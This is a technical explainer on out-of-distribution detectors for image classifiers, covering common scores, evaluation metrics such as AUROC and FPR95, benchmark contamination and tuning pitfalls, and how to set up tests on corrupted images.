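# Out-of-distribution detectors under input corruption, and what ensembling adds

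## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its errors are measured

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is added to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, to flag inputs that belong to none of them. It computes a number for each input and flags the input if the number is high enough. Without a detector, an image classifier picks one of its classes for every picture, whatever the picture shows, often with high apparent confidence. Researchers have proposed OOD detectors for medical imaging, driving and remote sensing, where a confident label on an unfamiliar object can do harm. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which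 also showed how to build tests for such detectors from existing datasets. Open-set recognition and novelty detection are names for much the same work.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to name dog breeds from photographs. If a user uploads a photo of a cat, the classifier returns a breed, perhaps Siberian husky, because it has no cat class. The detector should flag this photo. If another user uploads a blurry photo of a beagle taken from a moving car, the detector should let it through for the classifier to label as best it can, because beagle is one of its classes. A detector that measured only how much a photo differs from the training photographs would flag both, since both look unlike them.

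The cat is an example of semantic shift, a change in which classes appear. The blurred beagle is an example of covariate shift, in which inputs from a training class change only in appearance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists weather, illumination and sensor noise as typical causes of covariate shift. Corruption is one kind of covariate shift. It is accidental damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves the true class unchanged. An input from one of the training classes counts as in-distribution (ID) whether or not it is corrupted. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of detector benchmarks, states this rule with nearly the same example, that a blurry dog is still a dog. By the same rule, a blurred cat is still OOD for the dog classifier.

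Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition, which doesn't fit that rule well. It counts a distribution as OOD if some region holds nearly all of that distribution's probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Photographs of cars are OOD by this definition when the training set is a dataset of animals. Read literally, the definition also makes heavily blurred dogs OOD if the training set held only sharp ones. The benchmark goes by the label and counts the blurred dogs as ID. This choice affects how to read results on corrupted images, because a detector that flags a blurred beagle is correct under the formal definition but raises a false alarm under the benchmark's rule. The benchmark's choice is harder to defend when the blur is so heavy that no person could name the breed, since an operator might well want a flag in that case.

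The term "OOD" can also mislead, because papers on "OOD robustness" or "OOD generalization" usually study only covariate shift. For example, they test how well a dog-breed classifier still identifies breeds in blurred photos, but not how it handles photos of cats.

### From a photograph to a score

Inside the classifier the image passes through a stack of layers. The second-to-last layer yields a list of numbers, the feature vector $z(x)$, which has 512 entries in the small ResNet-18 network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. The final layer turns these features into one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

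$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

An OOD detector reduces some of this to a single OOD score $S(x)$ and flags the input when $S(x)$ is at or above a threshold $\lambda$. In every formula below, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. Many of the original papers use the opposite convention, with higher scores for familiar inputs, so their signs are reversed here.

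The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$$

A detector can use a classifier's top-class probability as its score because a trained network tends to give a higher one to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones. The probability is a poor guide when taken at face value, since Hendrycks and Gimpel got an average of 91% when they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. But a detector needs only the ordering of the scores, and real digits mostly scored higher than the noise.

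ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax and changes two things around it. It divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it nudges each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\right), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_c p_c(\tilde{x};T)$$

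The nudge tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. Liang and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$ in one experiment. At such a high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the remaining differences reflect how far the top logit is above the average logit. The method requires an extra backward pass through the network for every image, and someone has to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

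The energy score drops the softmax probability altogether and sums over the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

Training pushes energy down on inputs from the known classes, so a high energy suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show what MSP loses by comparison, using the identity $\log \max_c p_c(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a larger top logit, so part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels in this sum. They compare an image from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, on which they had trained the network) with an image of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, still gives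 this reason for preferring energy, explaining that softmax normalizes away the overall size of the logits. It also uses the sign convention adopted here.

The remaining scores compare the input's features with a record of the training data. For the Mahalanobis distance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

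$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, with each direction rescaled by how much the training features vary along it. The same unscaled distance therefore raises the score more in a direction where the training features vary little than in one where they vary a lot.

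The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) does without class centres. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one, written $\hat{z}$, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert \hat{z}(x) - \hat{z}_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

An input with few training images near it is probably unfamiliar. The value of $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

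The two distance scores make different assumptions about the features. Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each class as Gaussian. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax features "might also" be Gaussian because a Gaussian model with a shared covariance yields the same class probabilities as a softmax classifier. This is only weak evidence, since other feature distributions can give the same probabilities. When Sun and colleagues tested the features for normality, the test rejected it at the 5% level. KNN doesn't assume the features are Gaussian, but it stores much more data. For CIFAR-10, it stores 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, about 26 million numbers, while Mahalanobis stores only ten means and one matrix.

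ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, mixes both sources. Its designers first find the subspace that holds most of the variation in the training features. Write $r(x)$ for the part of the new input's feature vector that falls outside that subspace. The score, in its additive form, is

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert_2 + E(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, fitted on training data, that puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. An input can therefore score high because its features point somewhere the training features rarely went, or because its logits are weak.

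| Score | Computed from | Record of training data at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | outputs | none |
| Energy | outputs | none |
| ODIN | outputs, after a gradient step on the image | none |
| Mahalanobis | features | class means and covariance |
| KNN | features | a feature vector for every training image |
| ViM | features and outputs | main subspace and scaling constant |

Other methods alter the features of the input. ASH, for example, deletes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. These methods produce no score of their own (Rakotoarivony, 2025, *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*), so users usually pass the altered features to a simple score such as energy.

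The right-hand column of the table has practical consequences. KNN needs representations of the training images at run time, which Zhang and colleagues flag as a privacy risk. Lee and colleagues (2026) group Mahalanobis, ViM and KNN together because all three rely on the assumption that statistics gathered in training still describe later inputs. Blur changes the features of a beagle image, but the stored features of the training beagles stay the same. Blur also affects MSP and energy by weakening logits, but these methods have no stored reference that can become outdated.

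### Three meanings of "ensemble"

Papers in this field use "ensemble" for several arrangements that share little beyond averaging. A network ensemble combines the outputs or scores of several separately trained networks. Its standard form is the deep ensemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, class among the methods with explicit, independently parameterized members. A layer ensemble combines scores from several layers of one network. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores across layers. A detector ensemble combines different OOD scores on one network, as Rakotoarivony's proposed method does.

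The types of ensemble also differ in how much computation they need. An ensemble of five networks requires five rounds of training and five forward passes per image. Layer and detector ensembles need only one trained network and usually add much less computation, though a member such as KNN also needs its stored training features. The claim that "ensembling improves OOD detection" is therefore of little use to someone choosing a detector unless the paper makes clear what was combined.

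### Counting pairs: AUROC

Accuracy is a bad measure for detectors. If one upload in a hundred shows something other than a dog, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used measures that cover all thresholds, mainly the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of OOD inputs the detector catches against the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags.

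The area is also the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose the detector gives five pictures of dogs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four pictures of other things the scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. This gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a dog and a non-dog. The non-dogs at 0.8 and 0.9 each score higher than all five dogs, so ten of these pairs are in the right order. The non-dogs at 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than every dog except the one at 0.7, which adds eight more. In total, 18 of the 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 90%. Random scores would give about 50%.

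The AUROC of 90% measures how often the detector ranks a non-dog above a dog, not how often its decisions are correct. A deployed detector receives one picture at a time and compares its score with a threshold. With the threshold at 0.45, this detector catches all four non-dogs and wrongly flags one dog in five. With the threshold at 0.75, it flags no dogs but misses half of the non-dogs. The AUROC is 90% in both cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a scale that rates 90% or more as "excellent", though they call it debatable and imprecise. An operator who has to review every flagged dog by hand may find one in five too many.

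### AUPR and the mix of inputs

AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. In the example, the non-dogs rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th when inputs are sorted from highest score to lowest. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average, which is the usual estimate of the AUPR, is 89%. If there were ten times as many dogs with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would stay at 90%, but the AUPR would drop to 63% because ten dogs would now score 0.7, ahead of two of the non-dogs.

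AUPR also depends on which class the evaluator treats as positive, meaning the class to be found. With dogs as the positive class, the original nine scores give 94% instead of 89%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both versions for this reason. Across all of the OOD sets they used against handwritten digits, MSP had an AUPR of 76% with ID as positive, where a random detector would get 20%, and 98% with OOD as positive, where a random detector would get 80%. An AUPR is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the positive class and the base rate. The AUROC was 91% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

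### FPR95 measures two different errors

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike the two area metrics, it describes a detector at a single threshold, so it seems closer to how detectors are used in practice. The choice of positive class also causes more problems for FPR95 than for the area metrics.

With OOD as the positive class, the evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, and then counts how many ID inputs it flags along with them. FPR95 is then a rate of false alarms. With ID as the positive class, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID inputs pass, and counts how many OOD inputs slip through with them. FPR95 is then a rate of misses. With only nine scores, 95% has to mean all of them, and the same detector gets two quite different marks:

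| | OOD as positive | ID as positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold guarantees | the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs | the detector passes 95% of ID inputs |
| What FPR95 counts | dogs it flags | non-dogs it passes |
| Result in the example | 1 of 5, or 20% | 2 of 4, or 50% |

Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as positive and cites Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, although their own image tests treat ID as positive and report AUPR in both directions. The papers that introduced ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis and KNN scores for deep networks all treat ID as positive. Lee and colleagues report the true negative rate, the complement of the false positive rate, so their improvement over ODIN from 45.6% to 90.9% on one pair of datasets is a fall in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*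 (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. Usage is still split, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines ID as positive. When a paper does not name its positive class, the direction of its score can help, because authors who give high scores to familiar inputs usually, but not always, treat ID as positive. A reader can't tell which detector is better from an FPR95 of 30% in one paper and 40% in another without checking which class each paper treats as positive.

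Some papers also report "detection error", which has a similar flaw. Liang and colleagues compute it as the average of the two error rates at the 95% threshold. The 2026 calibration paper defines it as the smallest such average over all thresholds. On the nine scores above, with ID as positive, the two definitions give 25% and 10%.

Even when the convention is fixed, the metrics can rank two detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10, averaging results over six OOD datasets. With energy, FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution, fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUPR fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. On the dataset of texture photographs, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). The metrics can disagree because FPR95 reflects one point on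 the curve, while AUROC summarizes the whole curve, including thresholds no operator would use. Quoting only the 18-point drop in FPR95 is accurate, but it makes energy look better than the other two metrics do.

The version with ID as positive has a clear advantage for deployment because its threshold can be set with ID data alone, as Sun and colleagues stress, and an operator rarely has a fair sample of future OOD inputs. But it can hide the harm that corruption does. The threshold passes 95% of the ID inputs used to set it. If the evaluator resets it on blurred dogs, the false-alarm rate on blurred dogs is 5% by construction, and any harm from the blur can appear only as missed cats. A deployed detector normally keeps its original threshold, so the same blur can make it send many dogs to manual review.

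## Shortlisting detectors on standard benchmarks

Researchers have published dozens of OOD scores, and testing them all on corrupted images would be slow. The usual first step is to compare them on clean images and keep the best few. A detector that can't separate clean images of cats from clean images of dogs is unlikely to separate blurred ones.

### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because researchers had been testing detectors on such different datasets that nobody could compare the results. They charted the test settings of more than 100 conference papers and found no consistent pattern. Their suite fixes four benchmarks, each with its own known classes and OOD test sets:

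| Known classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
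| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of those classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content. The near sets contain everyday objects like those in CIFAR, while the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Sorting by content becomes ambiguous with 1,000 known classes, so for ImageNet they called a set "near" if existing detectors did badly on it, which makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD by construction.

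Many scores have settings to choose, such as $k$ in KNN. OpenOOD reserves some ID and OOD images for choosing them, and the reserved OOD classes don't appear in the test sets. It tries several settings, keeps the one with the best AUROC on the reserved images, and then runs the detector on the test images. For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and reported the mean and spread. For ImageNet-1K they mostly used one public ResNet-50. They computed AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, and their main table gives AUROC averaged separately over the near and far sets. A separate "full-spectrum" version adds corrupted and restyled ID images.

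### Results on clean images

The table below gives the AUROC in percent for eight post-hoc scores, which work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Each cell lists the near-OOD result first, then the far-OOD result.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
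| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

No score is best on every benchmark. KNN has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 but is five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K. ASH is best on ImageNet-1K but about 13 points below MSP on CIFAR-10. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the energy, is closer to MSP than either of them on both benchmarks.

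The table also shows that the newer scores add little on hard inputs. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats the 2016 baseline by more than ten points on far-OOD but by only about two on near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

Plain Mahalanobis distance is close to chance on near-OOD images once there are 1,000 classes. The relative version repairs most of this by subtracting a second distance, which uses one mean $\mu_0$ and one covariance $\Sigma_0$ for all the training images together:

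$$S_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = S_{\text{Maha}}(x) - (z(x)-\mu_0)^{\top}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_0)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the distance that measures how unusual the features are in general and leaves the part that depends on the classes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that change how the classifier is trained. On CIFAR-10, a network that also learns to predict an image's rotation reached 92.7% on near-OOD, two points above KNN. None of the training methods they tested on ImageNet-1K beat ASH. An operator who already has a trained classifier would have to retrain it to use any of these methods.

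### Results from 2025 and 2026

The OpenOOD project keeps a public leaderboard that accepts results from other researchers. Many recent tables copy from it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its comparison figures from the leaderboard and the original papers, and leaves a dash where a metric is missing. In *RankOOD* (2025), the ImageNet-200 averages for MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal. Copying is harmless if the new method ran on the same networks, but a table dated 2026 may contain few new measurements of older detectors.

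Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the comparison to newer networks. Their own method, RAS, sorts an image's activations by size and replaces them with the average sorted values from the training data. The largest activation gets the average largest value, the second largest gets the average second largest, and so on, after which they compute the energy. SCALE is a variant of ASH that rescales the activations without deleting any. The AUROCs below are averages over all the OOD sets of each benchmark:

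| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH (scaling version) | 82.9 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

SCALE beats ASH by 0.7 points on ResNet-50 but trails it by 0.2 on ImageNet-200. These gaps are too small to help an operator choose which of the two to deploy. The differences between columns are far larger. ASH is second on ResNet-50, but on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 its AUROC is 22.7%, well below chance, so it usually ranks an ID image as more suspicious than an OOD one.

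Guglielmo and Masana trace this failure to one ratio. ASH and SCALE both multiply activations by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. In a ResNet, a step called ReLU sets negative activations to zero, so $r$ is at least 1. If the activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the method counts the top two as large, $r$ is 10/8, or 1.25. ConvNeXt and ViT networks allow negative activations. If the activations are 5, 3, −4 and −5, $r$ is −1/8, so the method shrinks activations it should enlarge. To check for this before testing, an operator can look up whether the last feature layer can output negative numbers.

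RAS looks like the safest choice in this table, but its inventors made the comparison. In its favour, RAS has no setting to tune, and its inventors gave the rival methods the best settings found on held-out OOD images.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tests 21 post-hoc scores on eight networks. It also introduces a very hard OOD set of 655 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that carry a wrong label and show none of the 1,000 classes. Its FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution. On EVA02-L, the network that did best on the other OOD sets, the best score accepted 65.0% of these images, and ten of the other 20 scores came within three points of it. With 655 images, sampling error can move a single figure by almost four points. The AUROCs for the same network are much further apart. For example, Energy and relative Mahalanobis with rescaled features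 differ by two points in FPR95, but their AUROCs are 68.9% and 84.2%.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. MSP let through 85.8% of the images on ResNet-50 and 70.5% of the same set on EVA02-L. On ResNet-50, even the best of the 21 scores let through 80.2%. EVA02-L is larger and was trained on far more images, so its advantage isn't due to architecture alone.

The training recipe also changes how detectors rank, even when the architecture stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training on blends of each image with altered copies of itself (AugMix) raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, but MSP's only from 76.0% to 77.5%. Adding blends of two different images (RegMixup) on ImageNet-200 raised MSP by 0.8 points and lowered ASH by 3.0. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in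 training recipe. According to the summary of that study in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), no score was best for all recipes. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularization.

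Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark reports a top group instead of a single winner, made up of the scores whose ranks don't differ significantly from the best. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on distances and decision boundaries became more competitive on images further from the training distribution. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leaders were mainly scores that measure the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions, as the residual in ViM does. The benchmark's metrics also penalize a score for giving high confidence to misclassified ID images, so its rankings may differ from rankings by AUROC. The statistical test gives stronger evidence when it places a score in the top group than when it excludes one.

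### Tuning on the test source

A detector tuned on the same OOD images used to test it will perform better in the test than in service, where the operator doesn't know which OOD inputs will appear. Zhang and colleagues include the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers among those that chose settings this way. Readers can check for this in a paper's explanation of how it chose its settings. A paper that gives a different temperature or layer weight for each OOD dataset has almost certainly used those datasets for tuning.

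OpenOOD reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its reserved images come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images of other classes. Results on these two sets may therefore be inflated, and sets from other sources, such as NINCO or iNaturalist, deserve more weight. Training on OOD images raises the same issue. The method with the highest near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 trains on outliers that, as Zhang and colleagues note, resemble Tiny ImageNet.

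### Known classes hidden in OOD sets

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed one of its 1,000 classes.

| OOD set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
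| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In other cases the picture happens to contain a known object, such as a zebra in an image labelled "striped" in Textures.

These images can make a better network look worse. One OOD image shows a flying fox in front of oranges, and orange is a known class. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges and accepted the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 got credit for rejecting the image because it guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, the share of OOD images the transformer accepted fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis, so the contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis's advantage.

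SSB-hard is one of only two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks. If 41.6% of its images show a known class and a detector accepts 95% of them, as it does with ordinary ID images, it will accept at least 39.5% of SSB-hard however well it handles the rest. The best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on EVA02-L accepted only 33.1%, so it must have rejected many images that contain a known object, probably because the object was small or in the background. On the cleaned part of SSB-hard, the best detector was energy instead of ViM, and it accepted 24.0%. Across the 11 sets they checked, cleaning lowered the average from 22.6% to 12.2% and changed which detector was best on seven. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the cleaned sets hold only 151 to 383 images each.

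Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem, inspecting each of its 5,879 images, which span 64 classes, for known objects. Readers can check a paper for contamination by seeing whether any of its OOD sets were inspected this way. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, uses both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set. A statement that the class names don't overlap isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out cases like the zebra and the oranges.

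### Test sets that differ in image statistics

A detector can get a high AUROC without telling classes apart if the OOD images differ from the ID images in sharpness, resolution or colour. Zhang and colleagues kept resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene dataset LSUN out of OpenOOD because resizing had left obvious artifacts. They also made sure that each benchmark has a near-OOD set from the same source as the ID images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, both come from the larger Tiny Images collection.

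Results on individual sets can reveal that a detector depends on surface patterns. In *RankOOD*'s ImageNet-200 table, a Mahalanobis score that uses several layers gets 80.7% on Textures, 62.2% on iNaturalist and 50.5% on SSB-hard. It seems to distinguish close-ups of fabric from photographs of objects, but it can't distinguish one kind of object from another. A detector like this is a poor candidate for corrupted inputs, because noise and blur change surface patterns.

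A reader should look for at least one OOD set from the same source as the ID data, and be suspicious if the method does well on every set except that one. Anyone with the images can also check a test set by using file size or average sharpness as the OOD score. If that alone gives a high AUROC, a detector's good result on the set is weak evidence that it can detect new classes.

### Averages that hide a bad set

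Guglielmo and Masana report that RAS raises the AUROC of energy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.2 points, with results for individual sets ranging from a gain of 2.7 points on Textures to a loss of 3.0 on house numbers. Their overall averages weight every set equally, so the three far-OOD sets for ImageNet count for more than the two near-OOD sets.

An average over one dataset can hide just as much. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best average with Mahalanobis on a vision transformer, but this detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it classified as bagels. They also tested detectors on simple synthetic images that any detector should reject. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. A camera with a covered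 or broken lens produces similar images, so this failure could matter more in deployment than several points of average AUROC.

The remedy is to look for the results on each dataset, which are often in an appendix, and read the worst one before the average. If a paper reports only the average, readers can't rule out this kind of failure.

### One training run

Networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights get different AUROCs. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the standard deviation over Zhang and colleagues' three runs was 0.2 points for KNN, 0.3 for relative Mahalanobis and 2.4 for plain Mahalanobis. KNN's 0.8-point lead over relative Mahalanobis is probably real for this training recipe. The 0.45-point gap between MSP and energy is no larger than the spread of energy alone, so these data don't show which is better.

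All the post-hoc scores used the same three networks, so a paper could report how much one score beat another on each network. A half-point lead on all three would be more convincing than two separate averages.

A column without a "±" usually reports a single run, as in OpenOOD's results for ImageNet-1K. Where there is a "±", its meaning depends on what the researchers repeated. If they only drew new test images or reran a randomized step on one network, the "±" doesn't include the variation from training.

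### Choosing three or four candidates

Detector rankings depend so much on the network that a leaderboard can help identify candidates for another classifier, but not determine which will work best. It makes sense to include one score from each family in the corruption test, since two scores that use the same information are likely to fail together.

| Family | Candidate to start with | When to use something else |
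|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | MSP | Use energy if it does better on the operator's network; it did poorly on ConvNeXt-B. |
| Distances between features | Relative Mahalanobis | Try KNN on small, CIFAR-like tasks. |
| Features and outputs | ViM | Drop it if it accepts blank images. |
| Edited activations | ReAct or RAS | Try ASH or SCALE if the last feature layer has no negative values. |

Relative Mahalanobis is a sensible default because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it did well on NINCO with every network they tried, though on most of those networks it too failed several of their synthetic tests. Scaling the features to unit length may help. Mahalanobis scores with this scaling had the best FPR95 on six of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on their hard set. But Guglielmo and Masana found that scaling made the relative version worse on ResNet-50, so an operator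 should test it with and without scaling.

The comparison itself then takes five steps:

1. Run every candidate on the network that will go into service. If the operator trains that network, train it three times with different random seeds.
2. Choose settings with OOD images from a source that supplies none of the test images.
3. Test on NINCO or another inspected set, on a far-OOD set, and on a few hundred pictures of things that users might plausibly upload by mistake. Add some black, white and grey images.
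4. Compare the candidates on each set separately. Drop any that lose to MSP on most sets or accept the blank images. Measure running time as well, since Zhang and colleagues found that KNN and ASH were far slower than MSP or ReAct.
5. Treat candidates as tied if the gap between them is no larger than the spread across the three networks, and keep both unless they come from the same family.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to shortlist detectors without OOD images. They use eight measurements of how tightly a network's training features cluster by class to predict which scores will be competitive. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. The best score on its shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available score. They tested this transfer only between two convolutional networks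 on small-image datasets, so for now the method is better for adding candidates than for replacing the tests above.

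## Choosing and building the corruption test

So far, the shortlisted detectors have run only on clean images. Before testing them on damaged ones, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct answer. For example, a detector might flag most blurred photos of beagles. Whether that is correct depends on whether the operator wants people to check damaged photos or wants the classifier to label every dog.

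### Accept it, flag it, or flag only the errors

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for accepting the blurred beagle, because a detector that rejects every change in appearance works against machine learning's aim of generalizing beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source, then receives X-rays from other hospitals and machines. A detector that flagged all of these would leave the classifier usable only where its training data came from. It should still flag the bone X-rays and CT scans in the same benchmark. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on ensemble-based detection, also favors accepting changes in lighting, style and quality, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to cope with them.

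Yang and colleagues also designed a score for this policy. Features near the top of a network reflect both what an image shows and how it looks, while the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs mostly reflect how it looks. Their score, SEM, uses the second to correct the first:

$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(x_n) - \log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how common the image's top features are in the training data, and $p(x_n)$ does the same for the first-layer statistics. An odd style makes both values small, so its effect cancels. The formula assumes that content and style vary independently. This is less plausible under heavy blur, which removes the detail that distinguishes one breed from another.

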